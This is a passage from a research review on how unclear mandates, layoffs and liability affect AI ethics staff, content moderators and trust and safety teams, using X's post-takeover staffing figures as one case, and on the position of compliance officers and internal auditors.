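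Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups of people interested in responsible AI discussed an imaginary company. Several groups recommended a veto, available at many levels of the company, that no other consideration could override. Such a veto would be much stronger than the 14-day delay in the second job description for a head of AI safety, which the chief executive could overrule, but it would also allow one mistaken reviewer to end a good project.

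The people who could stop a launch were often lawyers. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer said a regulation required something, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Ethics staff relied on lawyers' authority when they could. Ruth asks the legal department whether the software might unlawfully disadvantage disabled applicants, but the lawyer isn't sure. Four days before launch, the product manager offers to put a warning in the manual and a proper fix in the next version, and Ruth accepts. Ethics staff at several companies made similar compromises, spreading fixes over a series of releases.

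Six weeks after the launch, the company merges the transcription team into another division. The manager who promised the fix now runs a different product, and his successor has never heard of the promise. He made it in conversation, so Ruth has to start again with people she doesn't know.

Ali and colleagues count reorganizations as the third barrier to ethics work, after the priority given to launches and the difficulty of measuring ethics. Several of their interviewees said their companies often rearranged teams. Frequent reorganization fits with Agile, a style of software development in which teams split work into small pieces, release often and change direction when needed. The intern who had to find an impossible proof said that managers treated the company's structure like its website, trying small changes to see which improved the numbers. He had three bosses in three months, and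 he couldn't get information that would have helped him do the job and avoid repeating past projects.

This evidence is thinner than the paper's summary suggests. The detailed example of lost knowledge comes from one intern, who would struggle to learn a company's history on a three-month placement under any boss. The loss of relationships, which is what hurt Ruth, is the researchers' inference. They write that reorganizations "could also mean" disrupted relationships, but they don't report that this happened to any interviewee. The inference is still reasonable, since so many of the interviewees got things done through people they knew.

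### Policies that don't reach the product

Ruth's company can truthfully tell the public that it tests its software for bias against disabled people. Organizational researchers distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the first, staff don't follow a company's policy. In the second, they follow it, but it has little connection with its intended result. Ruth's case is the second kind, because she ran the test but the release didn't depend on what she found.

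Ali and colleagues argue that AI ethics is especially prone to the second kind. They draw on the sociologists Bromley and Powell, who expect it where results are hard to measure and a few insiders champion a cause from outside the organization. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews fit this description. Ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem doesn't interfere with anyone's work. One team built a fairness measure into the platform its company uses to test every product change, but then had difficulty getting people to act on it.

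Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often managers approve an update that has failed a bias threshold. If 40 updates fail in a year and managers release 38 of them unchanged, the threshold has almost no effect on releases, however carefully the team chose it.

Ali and colleagues report that ethics staff do get products changed, though inconsistently. They therefore consider it too simple to call such arrangements "ethics washing", as critics often do, meaning that the company only wants to look responsible. They call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", who have to build support for each change because they have no authority to demand it. One interviewee in trust and safety, whom they call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team. Then he worked out with the team's manager and a friendly engineer who should attend when he presented his results. Another interviewee,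 a doctoral student, said she had to message engineers often enough to get answers but not so often that she annoyed them. In Rakova and colleagues' study, several people said that others listened to their concerns because of their own seniority.

This is skilled work, and it sometimes succeeds where a formal process would produce only a completed form. But a company can't hand it over. If Ruth had a written right to test each product eight weeks before release, her successor would have it too. As things stand, her successor will get her job title and her files, and will have to find out which engineers answer messages. (How much a team loses in this way is a question for the research on knowledge loss.)

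Relying on personal influence may also make people more likely to leave. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle, without protection or recognition of the pressure. The company depended on him because it hadn't given the job any authority, and this seems to have been a large part of why he quit. This is only one case, and although some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also left their organizations within about a year, the paper doesn't give their number or their reasons.

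When ethics staff leave, volunteers may take over their work. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees was informally asked to continue some of it, unpaid, after the company laid off a senior full-time employee. Volunteers depend even more on goodwill, because the work competes with the job they are paid to do.

Ethics staff may be almost unknown outside their immediate contacts. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their employer had a responsible AI or AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. This was only a quick check, but a product manager who doesn't know that an ethics team exists will not consult it.

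### When a loose role helps

Most of the 15 people with official responsible AI roles in Rakova and colleagues' study said they benefited from being able to shape their loosely defined roles themselves. But Rakova and colleagues also report that uncertainty about roles caused responsible AI work to be overlooked. A data scientist who volunteered for this work had seen ethical concerns but struggled to get their managers and the responsible AI team to talk to each other, and more senior people made the decisions.

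The two findings are compatible if people with an official role had support that the volunteers lacked. Those with an official role were paid for the work and, presumably, had a manager who expected it to take up their time. The volunteers were at least as free to decide what to do, but nobody had to give them time to do it. This is only a plausible reading, because the paper doesn't compare the two groups directly.

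There are good reasons to leave some of the job undefined. A machine learning engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that in such a new field, people need to be flexible and invent processes as they go. A detailed job description from 2019 might have covered bias in systems that sort loan applications but omitted chatbots. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, add that technology companies are good at solutions that work everywhere, while ethical harms depend on specific contexts. Ruth's stammering problem is an example, since a standard fairness test might well compare men with women and not cover speech.

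The strongest precedent comes from privacy. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that ambiguity about what privacy required of companies led them to rely on their privacy officers' judgment, which gave those officers autonomy and power. By contrast, Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Waldman, who argues that vague privacy laws let companies decide for themselves what compliance meant, and that they chose definitions that suited their business. A vague law can probably have both effects, since a company that relies on experts to interpret the law also has more reason to want interpretations that suit its business.

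The ambiguity that helped privacy officers was about what the company had to do. Ambiguity about whether an officer may see a product, or whom she can appeal to, is different. A loosely defined role helps Ruth if she can decide to study stammering without asking permission. It stops helping when the product manager is just as free to define her role, because he may decide that it doesn't cover his product.

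One way to test a mandate is to ask whether the person in the job can make any decision that others must respect. A company could let an ethics team choose its topics and methods but set rules for when the team gets access, who must respond to its findings, and how quickly disagreements reach an executive. The company doesn't have to get these rules right at the start. The release reviews that began as optional gave ethics staff time to learn which questions were worth asking before anyone had to answer them. But a company may keep calling its process experimental for years because that suits the people who would have to follow it.

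### Clearer jobs, similar priorities

The jobs have changed since all three sets of interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individuals typically started the work on their own initiative and improvised. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly found specialized jobs, internal audits, steering committees and what the review calls "clearer mandates". Some companies now count good documentation of a model's evaluation toward an employee's performance targets, which would have helped the volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study.

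Priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics staff still often work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set. Their teams are understaffed, and staff take on work outside their formal roles to keep the work going, which many of the studies link to burnout. Deng and colleagues also cite studies in which roles lacked job security or responsibility for documentation was unclear.

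These figures count papers, so a problem that appears in three-quarters of them may not occur in three-quarters of companies. Most of the studies were based on interviews, and only two were controlled experiments. There is therefore decent evidence that the jobs have become better defined, but very little on whether this has made products safer.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a clearer mandate would leave other obstacles in place. One of them, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, describes researchers who went into a company to improve its responsible AI (RAI) templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings, they concluded that the more pressing problem was that many of the people who were supposed to use these tools felt little connection to them or resisted them. The study covers only one organization, though its researchers had heard similar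 things from colleagues elsewhere.

The other study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), asked product managers what kept them from using generative AI responsibly. About 46% named a lack of resources or tools, 37% named a lack of incentives, and 17% were unclear about what was expected or how responsible use related to their role. Uncertainty was more prominent in the accompanying interviews, including uncertainty about what the company meant by responsibility. Even so, a product manager may understand what the ethics team wants but have no time or reason to do it.

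Much of this research concerns fairness, transparency and documentation. Staff who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities may have a different experience, and at some companies their formal position is clearer than Ruth's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that a safety advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes every final decision on deployment. The review scored OpenAI at 75% for defining how it makes these decisions. Members of the advisory group know who decides, which Ruth had to find out, but like her they can't delay a release under this rule.

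## Turnover and staff cuts in content moderation and trust and safety

No reliable annual turnover rate exists for content moderators and trust and safety staff. Platforms publish headcounts, researchers measure distress and journalists report layoffs, but hardly anyone publishes both the number of departures and the number of people employed. Interviews can show why Dave left his AI ethics job, but not how many people like him leave each year.

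### Headcounts instead of turnover

TikTok says it has 40,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, according to the Reuters report *TikTok Slashes Trust and Safety Team* (Goh, 2025). That figure and Meta's 40,000 would together make up most of the Trust & Safety Professional Association's worldwide estimate, so the three counts probably include different jobs and perhaps different shares of outsourced moderators.

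Even an exact headcount doesn't show how many people left. A team of 100 that loses 40 people and hires 40 in a year ends with the same headcount, despite 40% turnover. If it hires only ten, its headcount falls by 30, although 40 people left. A drop in headcount therefore gives only the minimum number of departures.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, but these figures also don't measure turnover. They would show if a platform halved its Dutch-speaking team, but not if the whole team turned over twice in a year while its size stayed the same.

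Many moderators work for outsourcing firms. As Blackwell notes, these firms also label data and run customer support, so a firm's overall turnover rate would not show the rate among its moderators. Contract length also makes turnover harder to measure. If a firm hires 100 moderators on one-year contracts and renews 60 of them, it has lost 40 people, though perhaps none of them resigned, and it may or may not count them as turnover. There is no reliable figure for the typical length of a moderator's contract.

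The professional association's surveys of the field are mainly about pay. Its *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report* covers salaries, benefits and working conditions. A second survey closed in September 2026, and the association hopes to publish the findings in early to mid 2027. According to the survey's page, *Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*, people who have lost their jobs may take part if they worked in the field within the past 12 months, so the results will miss those who left earlier and did not return.

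The remaining evidence is impressions from inside the companies. One researcher who took part in Blackwell's workshops said that many people at Facebook didn't last more than a year on some of the teams working on safety topics. If the average stay on a team were a year, the team would replace the equivalent of all its members annually. But this is one person's estimate from 2022, and it includes people who moved to another team as well as those who left the company.

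### What drives moderators out

Disturbing material is the best-known reason for moderators to leave, and there is strong evidence that many are unwell. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines. They also spent three months following 45 US workers, who were either moderators or part of a comparison group of data labelers and tech-support workers. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. In diagnostic interviews, the US moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder.

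The amount of distressing material did not fully explain these differences. Moderators also tended to be more depressed if they thought their employer gave little priority to wellness, were under continuing stress, or coped by avoiding their problems. But the study did not measure who quit, and it included only people who had moderated for at least three months, so it missed anyone who left sooner. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies of reviewers' well-being and little agreement about what such studies should measure.

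*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to turnover because it covers former moderators as well as current ones. The 134 participants came from 12 African countries, and nearly all had moderated for Meta or TikTok. Over half had severe or moderately severe psychological distress, and former moderators were more distressed than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting harm from the job. It could also mean that the most distressed people leave first, and data from a single point in time aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

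Their comparison between platforms has a similar problem. About 78% of the Meta moderators had distress at this level, against 47% of the TikTok moderators. But the researchers did not recruit anyone who still worked on Meta's content, because they worried that the moderators at a secret new site might be under close scrutiny. All 49 Meta moderators had therefore left the job, while more than half of the TikTok moderators were still in it.

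In the interviews that accompanied the survey, moderators also blamed poor pay, toxic workplaces and ineffective wellness programs. Some had moved to another country for the job and later had to live with expired work permits. The outsourcing firm Sama, for instance, relocated people from across sub-Saharan Africa to its hub in Kenya. These conditions don't necessarily produce high turnover, because a moderator with no savings and no valid permit may be unable to leave. A low turnover rate at such a site would therefore be weak evidence that people wanted to stay.

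When quotas cause moderators to leave, the employer often makes the decision. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to several moderators who had been fired for missing their targets, including one in Honduras who was in a severe mental health crisis at the time. Many moderators considered the targets attainable, while others thought nobody could sustain them. Moderators who are fired may never have intended to quit, so the usual surveys of intention would not have predicted their departure.

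Moderators also have to keep up with changing rules. Jan Smole, who had worked on moderation at both Facebook and TikTok, told Blackwell that the policies were unclear, ever-changing and overwhelmingly detailed. Another participant described a gap between a policy, which states what the platform considers harmful, and the steps that reviewers receive. According to *How to protect moderators from the effects of less severe content*, a page by the outsourcing firm TaskUs, the firm's researchers also argue that vague policies and fragmented workflows can harm moderators' health and performance.

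Unclear rules do more damage when moderators have little time. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, and they may make thousands of decisions in a shift. At 20 seconds each, a moderator makes 1,260 decisions in seven hours. If she spends three minutes asking a supervisor what a new rule means, she has time for nine fewer decisions. Smole said that moderators under this pressure find ways to cut corners, which leads to mistakes.

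This is only partly role ambiguity. The moderator may know exactly what her employer expects, such as 1,260 decisions with 95% accuracy, and still not know whether a particular post counts as a threat. On the standard questionnaire, she might well score as having a clear role. Her problem is closer to role conflict, because she can be fast or careful but can't meet both targets.

Volunteer moderators are a useful comparison because they have no wages, contracts or production quotas. For *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed people who had moderated Facebook groups and Reddit communities. According to the summary in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), the two main reasons for quitting were too little time and struggles with other moderators in the group. Harmful behavior by moderation team leaders also caused distress, which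 was related to the reasons for quitting.

*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia administrators, concludes from this and related research that paid moderators quit over traumatic content, while volunteers often quit over conflict, burnout and unsupportive leaders. This contrast is probably too simple. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests* (2023) also lists daily exposure to toxic behavior among the sources of volunteers' burnout. Research on paid moderators mostly measures distress, so it doesn't establish that traumatic content is their main reason for quitting.

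Volunteer moderators show that a bad team can drive people out even when pay and job security play no part. Some of their conflicts may well be about who is supposed to do what, since volunteers often share the work unevenly. Others may just come from personal dislike. Overload is also common. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) describes a survey of mostly volunteer-run networks such as Mastodon, which had an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users. One in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion.

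### Better jobs with little influence

Salaried trust and safety staff usually earn more than outsourced moderators and see less of the worst material. Many stay in the field for a long time. Of the 47 people Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 34 had at least ten years' experience, and all but two still worked in trust and safety or a related field in the technology sector. They stayed because they wanted to protect people, enjoyed difficult problems and thought highly of their colleagues.

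This sample is weak evidence about why people leave, because almost everyone in it stayed. But the third reason for staying suggests how layoffs could lead to resignations. If people stay partly for their colleagues, dismissing half a team also gives the rest less reason to stay. Shulruff and Menking quote one interviewee who said that layoffs affected every department but that trust and safety was "usually really gutted", which hurt morale among those who remained.

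The interviewees' complaints resemble Ruth's. They felt responsible for addressing serious harm but had limited freedom to do so, and other teams saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products. Staff in India had a further disadvantage because most senior managers were in the United States, where the working day overlapped with theirs by only three or four hours.

Blackwell found much the same among 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and nonprofit organizations who attended six online workshops in June and July 2022. Smole said it was very hard for engineering or policy staff to convince chief executives of anything they had learned from their work. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, described foreign governments asking Facebook to remove "fake accounts" that actually belonged to their critics. Managers sometimes told staff to comply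 to appease a government, and the staff felt morally conflicted. This is what Kahn and colleagues call person-role conflict, and a clearer job description would not have helped.

Even the most senior participants were unclear about how to measure success. Del Harvey, a former vice president of trust and safety at Twitter, said there was no real definition of successful moderation at scale. A designer at a game company said that almost nobody in the field felt they had good measures, and that convincing the rest of the company they were doing well was a particular struggle. Disabato said that Facebook's performance reviews rewarded new features over essential work such as dealing with the outsourcing sites, so people dropped that work.

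Some turnover moves expertise between companies without destroying it. Robyn Caplan, a researcher, told the workshops that the major companies had a serious retention problem and were hiring from one another. A policy writer who switches platforms keeps her general skills, but her old employer loses what she knew about its rules.

Blackwell has worked at Facebook and Twitter, and she recruited participants partly through people she already knew. This probably made participants more candid, but it also left out most outsourced moderators, whose jobs are the least secure. Testimony from current and former staff in a report by 5Rights, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, is consistent with her findings. The report, announced in *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*, argues that a lack of industry-wide standards leaves these staff without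 real authority.

### How much of the turnover unclear roles could explain

None of these studies measured both role ambiguity and actual departures, so any estimate must rely on data from other occupations. Consider a hypothetical outsourcing firm that loses 40 of every 100 moderators in a year. The correlation of about .13 estimated earlier between role ambiguity and leaving would mean that about 45 of every 100 moderators with less clear roles leave, compared with 35 of every 100 with clearer ones. If the firm could make everyone's role as clear as in the second group, it would lose 35 of every 100 instead of 40, so unclear roles would account for about one departure in eight.

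Ambiguity alone accounts for only about one departure in fourteen if the calculation also uses Jackson and Schuler's figures to adjust for the overlap between ambiguity and role conflict.

Both estimates assume that ambiguity causes people to leave, which the surveys could not establish. The estimates are probably too high for outsourced moderators, because their jobs are tightly specified and the content, pay and quotas give them plenty of other reasons to leave. They may be too low for policy staff and researchers inside a platform, who have more reason to wonder what their job is for and can find another one more easily.

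The estimates also leave out layoffs, which don't depend on how employees feel about their roles. An unclear mandate could still affect a manager's decision about whom to lay off, because a team that can't say what success looks like will find it hard to defend its budget.

### Twitter's safety staff after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask the company how it dealt with online hate and how many people worked on safety. The regulator published the answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), including exact headcounts for the day before the takeover and seven months later.

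| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed as contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Staff working only on hateful conduct | 0 | 0 | none |

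*Figures that X Corp. gave to eSafety.*

Press accounts disagree about how much X cut its public policy staff. LatestLY's *Australia slams Elon Musk-owned X for massive cuts in trust, safety teams* puts the cut at 68%, but going from 68 people to 15 is a 78% cut. The 68% figure probably comes from mistaking the original headcount for the percentage.

The 52% cut in directly employed moderators amounted to 56 people, because nearly all of Twitter's moderators were contractors. Including contractors, the company went from 2,720 moderators to 2,356, a fall of 13%. The cut was much deeper among engineers, who worked on the technical side of safety.

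The rows of the table can't be added to or subtracted from one another. In the Asia-Pacific region, the company reported 111 trust and safety staff before the takeover but more than 2,000 contract moderators. The regional figure for trust and safety staff must therefore exclude most moderators, even though its label includes contractors, and it is unclear whether the worldwide figure does too. The figures also don't separate layoffs from resignations. They show only that at least 1,213 trust and safety staff left in seven months, and more if the company hired anyone in that time.

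X had nobody who worked only on hateful conduct, but this was also true the day before Musk took over, so his cuts did not create the gap. X told eSafety that a broader team covered hateful conduct and worked with others on policies about toxicity in general. That arrangement could work, but the team then has to divide its time between hateful conduct and everything else it covers.

Responses to users' reports became slower. The median time to answer a report of a hateful tweet rose 20%, from 10 hours to 12. For direct messages, it rose 75%, from 16 hours to 28. If 28 hours was the median, about half of the reports about direct messages took longer than that, although the regulator's press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, says users waited up to 28 hours.

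The difference between tweets and direct messages makes sense if staffing matters, because Twitter had automated tools to detect hateful tweets but relied entirely on user reports for direct messages. However, it identified only 18 hateful direct messages during the reporting period of about 16 months, so the 75% figure may be based on few reports.

The remaining staff also seem to have had more work. X counted about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, an increase from roughly 3,100 a day to 3,800, or 23%. With 13% fewer moderators, each would have had about 42% more reports to handle. This estimate is rough because eSafety introduces the figures as reports in Australia but labels them as reports "from all users", and because moderators also handle other kinds of reports.

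The share of reports that X upheld fell from 0.86% to 0.75% between the two periods, which eSafety did not consider a significant change. X took longer to respond to reports, but there is little sign that it became more or less likely to uphold them.

X resisted the inquiry. Several of its first answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant, according to eSafety, and the company corrected some of them only after the deadline. An internal document in eSafety's *LOG 65 Document Set* (2024) records that X's representatives asked the regulator in November 2023 for time to seek an injunction against publication.

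X's main defense was that it now limited the reach of hateful posts instead of always removing them. It said it had labeled more than 700,000 posts, that labeled posts received 81% less reach than healthy ones, and that only 4% of authors appealed. More than a third of authors deleted the post themselves after learning of the restriction. These figures cover only the posts that X caught, so they don't measure how many it missed, which is the number that losing staff would be most likely to affect.

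### Why the staff cuts can't take all the blame

Researchers outside the company found more hate on the platform after the takeover. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose figures eSafety quotes, counted an average of 12,762 antisemitic tweets in English per week after the takeover, up from 6,204 before. Blackwell, citing 2023 research by Hickey and colleagues, says the average proportion of hate speech quadrupled in the weeks after Musk arrived. Such figures depend heavily on the period and on which users and words researchers count.

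A longer study by Hickey and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, found that the increase lasted beyond the initial reaction to the news. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase and stayed high until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled. But the rise began just before Musk completed the purchase, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

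In November 2022, X began restoring accounts it had banned. It told eSafety it had restored 6,103 accounts, which the regulator understood to cover Australia only, while media reports put the worldwide number at about 62,000. X had suspended 194 of the 6,103 for hateful conduct. It said it had assessed the risk of all the accounts it restored, but it did not monitor any of them more closely afterwards. In December 2022, X also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers.

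Suppose a restored account posts a slur that stays up for a day. Restoring the account made the post possible, the new approach to reach may have kept it from being removed, and the staff shortage may have delayed the decision. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, similarly blamed the combination of staff cuts and restored accounts for "a bit of a perfect storm".

Response times by region could help separate these causes, but the regulator's summary doesn't include them. Calculations from eSafety's table show that the number of contract moderators fell by 7% in the Asia-Pacific region and by 27% elsewhere. If response times had slowed much more for posts handled outside the region, the cuts would be the likely reason, since the policy on banned accounts applied everywhere.

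For now, the slower responses are better evidence of the effect of the staff cuts than the rise in hate is. Fewer staff and more reports lead fairly directly to a longer queue. The amount of hate also depends on who is on the platform, what they think they can get away with and what its software promotes.

X continued to reduce its moderation staff. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that, according to the company's own reports under the Digital Services Act, its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% since the previous report. The team covered seven EU languages, down from 11.

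### Relocation, layoffs and AI since 2025

Other platforms have since changed or cut their safety teams, often without giving numbers. Blackwell recounts that in January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program and said it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. It also greatly reduced its automated detection and demotion of content. A relocation can shrink a team without layoffs, because employees who can't move have to leave, and the company can record their departures as resignations.

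In October 2024, TikTok laid off hundreds of employees, many of them in Malaysia, as it shifted to greater use of AI in moderation. Goh reports that it cut its trust and safety staff again in February 2025, though Reuters could not immediately establish by how many. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk and planned to move some of the work to other European offices and to outside firms.

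TikTok's chief executive had earlier told the US Senate that the company would spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety. The layoffs are consistent with that statement, because a company can spend more on software while employing fewer people. Neither the budget nor the headcount alone is enough to tell whether users are better protected.

AI can take over a lot of moderation, including some work that nobody should have to do by hand. In Shulruff and Menking's interviews, one person recalled the execution videos the Islamic State group circulated in about 2014. Each time moderators took one down, somebody uploaded it again. He thought a thousand people could not have kept up, so his team asked the engineers for a tool to find every copy. But people still have to tell such systems what to look for. Another interviewee described having to update automated models as new slurs appeared.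 If a platform automates the easy decisions, the remaining moderators may spend more of their day on disturbing or ambiguous cases, which could make the job harder to stay in.

*Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that no leader in the field appeared to have resigned over that year's policy reversals and then spoken about it publicly. It also described the field's priorities shifting from human rights toward legal compliance. That shift could give a trust and safety team a clearer mandate and a stronger argument against further cuts, but it could also leave the team with little to say about harm that is legal.

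## Compliance officers and internal auditors: authority, liability and tenure

If trust and safety work is turning into legal compliance, its staff may be able to learn what to expect from the experience of compliance officers. Internal auditors do related work, checking whether their company's controls function, for example whether somebody can pay an invoice without a second signature. They report to managers and usually also to the audit committee, a group of directors that oversees the company's accounts.

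Compliance officers and internal auditors share some of the difficulties of safety work. The company they check pays their salaries. They can report a weakness, but a manager normally decides whether to fix it, and if it later causes a scandal, people will ask why nobody caught it. They do have more support than most safety teams, from professional bodies, written standards and regulators who take an interest in their authority. If a problem persists among auditors despite this support, a better job description alone probably won't remove it from a safety team.

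### Authority and independence

Internal auditors are of little use unless they report things that managers would rather not hear. In *Commitment to independence by internal auditors*, Ahmad and Taylor (2009) studied whether unclear and conflicting roles weaken auditors' commitment to doing so. They surveyed internal auditors at listed companies in Malaysia, using standard questionnaires adapted to the auditor's job, and received 101 usable responses. Auditors with more role ambiguity or more role conflict were significantly less committed to independence.

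Ambiguity about exercising authority and about time pressure mattered most. Suppose an auditor suspects that a sales director has been approving his own expenses. She will demand the receipts if she knows she can, but if she isn't sure, she may ask politely, get no answer and write a milder report. If the director's boss is happy with that report, performance ratings won't reflect the harm, which may be another reason the link between ambiguity and rated performance is so weak.

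The most important conflict was between the auditors' personal values and what others, including their managers and their profession, expected of them. A company can tell an auditor what authority she has, but it can do little about a disagreement between her and her profession.

In a sample of 101 people, a simple correlation has to be about .20 or stronger to be statistically significant, which means it accounts for at least 4% of the variance. The links are therefore unlikely to be negligible, although significant correlations in small surveys tend to be larger than the true ones. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as in most surveys of role ambiguity.

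Ethics and compliance officers can have a clear title and still lack standing. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues, 2014) found that companies had hired most of these officers to help answer outside challenges to the company's legitimacy. The officers then had to establish their own legitimacy inside the company. Outside pressure created the "ethics owner" jobs at technology companies in much the same way. The 2014 study used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from observations instead of testing a hypothesis, so it can't show how much low standing affects an officer's results.

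Part of the difficulty is measuring success. In the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), den Nieuwenboer asks what a rise in calls to an ethics program means. If calls rise from 40 one year to 70 the next, employees may have started to trust the program, or there may be more misconduct to report. A skeptical manager can treat either number as a failure. An officer may still persuade colleagues to take her seriously eventually, but her successor will have to persuade them again, as Ruth's would.

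### Answering for other people's misconduct

Suppose Elena is chief compliance officer and also runs human resources at a small investment adviser, a firm that manages clients' money. She asks for an assistant and for the reports that list unusual trades. The firm's president refuses both. A year later, it emerges that a trader has been keeping the most profitable trades for himself, and the regulator asks why Elena didn't notice.

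Her situation is realistic. The law firm Rich May's *SEC Publishes Observations Regarding Advisor Compliance Program Figure* summarizes what examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, found at advisers. Some compliance chiefs couldn't see crucial information, such as reports on trading exceptions. Others knew little about their firm's strategy because they rarely dealt with senior managers, or heard about decisions with compliance implications only after others had made them. Brasseur (2023) reports that the SEC found newly registered advisers giving their compliance chiefs too few resources, and sometimes extra duties that took time away from compliance. These findings show that the problem exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

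The SEC can bring charges against a compliance officer personally. In a 2020 speech, SEC Commissioner Peirce noted that people still relied on a 2015 speech by the agency's enforcement director to understand when compliance officers might face charges (Peirce, 2020). The director had named three kinds of case: the officer took part in misconduct unrelated to her compliance duties, she obstructed or misled SEC staff, or there was a "wholesale failure" to carry out her responsibilities. According to the National Law Review, the third has caused more dispute than the first two, which are generally uncontroversial.

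Elena reviewed no unusual trades for a year because she never received the reports. Without that explanation, her record looks like a complete failure. The New York City Bar Association (2023) warns that compliance officers can face liability for missing what someone decides, in hindsight, they should have detected. It says the threat may discourage them from doing appropriate work, isolate them from the rest of the business or, at the extreme, lead them to leave compliance for fear of being held responsible for other people's misconduct.

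Isolation could make the original problem worse. If Elena worries that advising on a new product will make her responsible for it, she may stay away from the meetings. Colleagues may also stop telling her about problems, because she has to act on any she knows about. She would then know less about the firm and be more likely to miss the next trader.

Liability also gives officers a reason not to stay too long. If Elena thinks she has a 1% chance each year of facing a charge that would end her career, her chance over ten years is almost 10%. She can't reduce it much by working harder, because the president controls the reports. She may be drawn to a new employer that gives her access to them, even at a lower salary. Dave, who left his AI ethics job because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection, seems to have reasoned similarly.

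It is much less clear how many officers leave for this reason. The law firm Troutman's *The Watchdogs Are Being Watched* describes growing enforcement against compliance chiefs and the fear it creates, but people can fear a rare event and still stay in their jobs for years. Liability may even help some officers, because a compliance chief who can tell the president "I could lose my career over this" has a better argument for getting the reports than one who can only cite a policy.

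Regulators can also pursue the person who had the authority. Jaeger (2015) reports that the SEC suspended the former president of an advisory firm for a year because he consistently ignored the compliance chief's requests for resources, which led to the firm's compliance failures. If Elena kept the email in which the president refused her an assistant, it would help show who was responsible. Her president might also be more willing to approve the request if he knew about the earlier case. The UK's rules for senior managers in finance go further by requiring firms to record in advance who is responsible for what.

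### How long compliance chiefs stay

ThinkAdvisor's trade-press article *The Evolving Role of the CCO* (2018) puts the average tenure of a chief compliance officer at only three years. At five banks that had recently appointed new compliance chiefs, none of the predecessors took another compliance job next. One moved to a different post at the same bank, and three left their banks.

The three-year average is weak evidence of how long compliance chiefs in general stay. Banks that have just replaced their compliance chief are a poor sample for measuring tenure, and the average excludes the former compliance chief of Goldman Sachs as an exception. If four people serve three years each and a fifth serves 12, the average is 4.8 years with the fifth person and three without. The predecessors' next jobs may be more revealing. If compliance chiefs have no further job to move to within compliance,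 an ambitious person has less reason to stay in the field.

*Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times*, by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, covers a wider group of companies. In 2015, the firm found that 35% had hired a new chief compliance officer in the previous three years, and that 43% of the hires came from outside. Nearly five years later, the share with a new chief was 39%. The firm considers this high turnover, though recruiters have a commercial interest in the idea that executives change jobs often.

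Its numbers imply much longer tenures than ThinkAdvisor's. If compliance chiefs are equally likely to leave at any time, and each hire replaced someone, 35% of companies hiring over three years means about 13% of chiefs leave each year and the average stay is about seven years. If the average stay were three years, about 63% of companies would have hired someone. The estimate is rough because some companies may have been hiring their first compliance chief and others may have replaced theirs twice. It is also hard to call 13% a year high without knowing how often the same companies replaced their finance chiefs or top lawyers.

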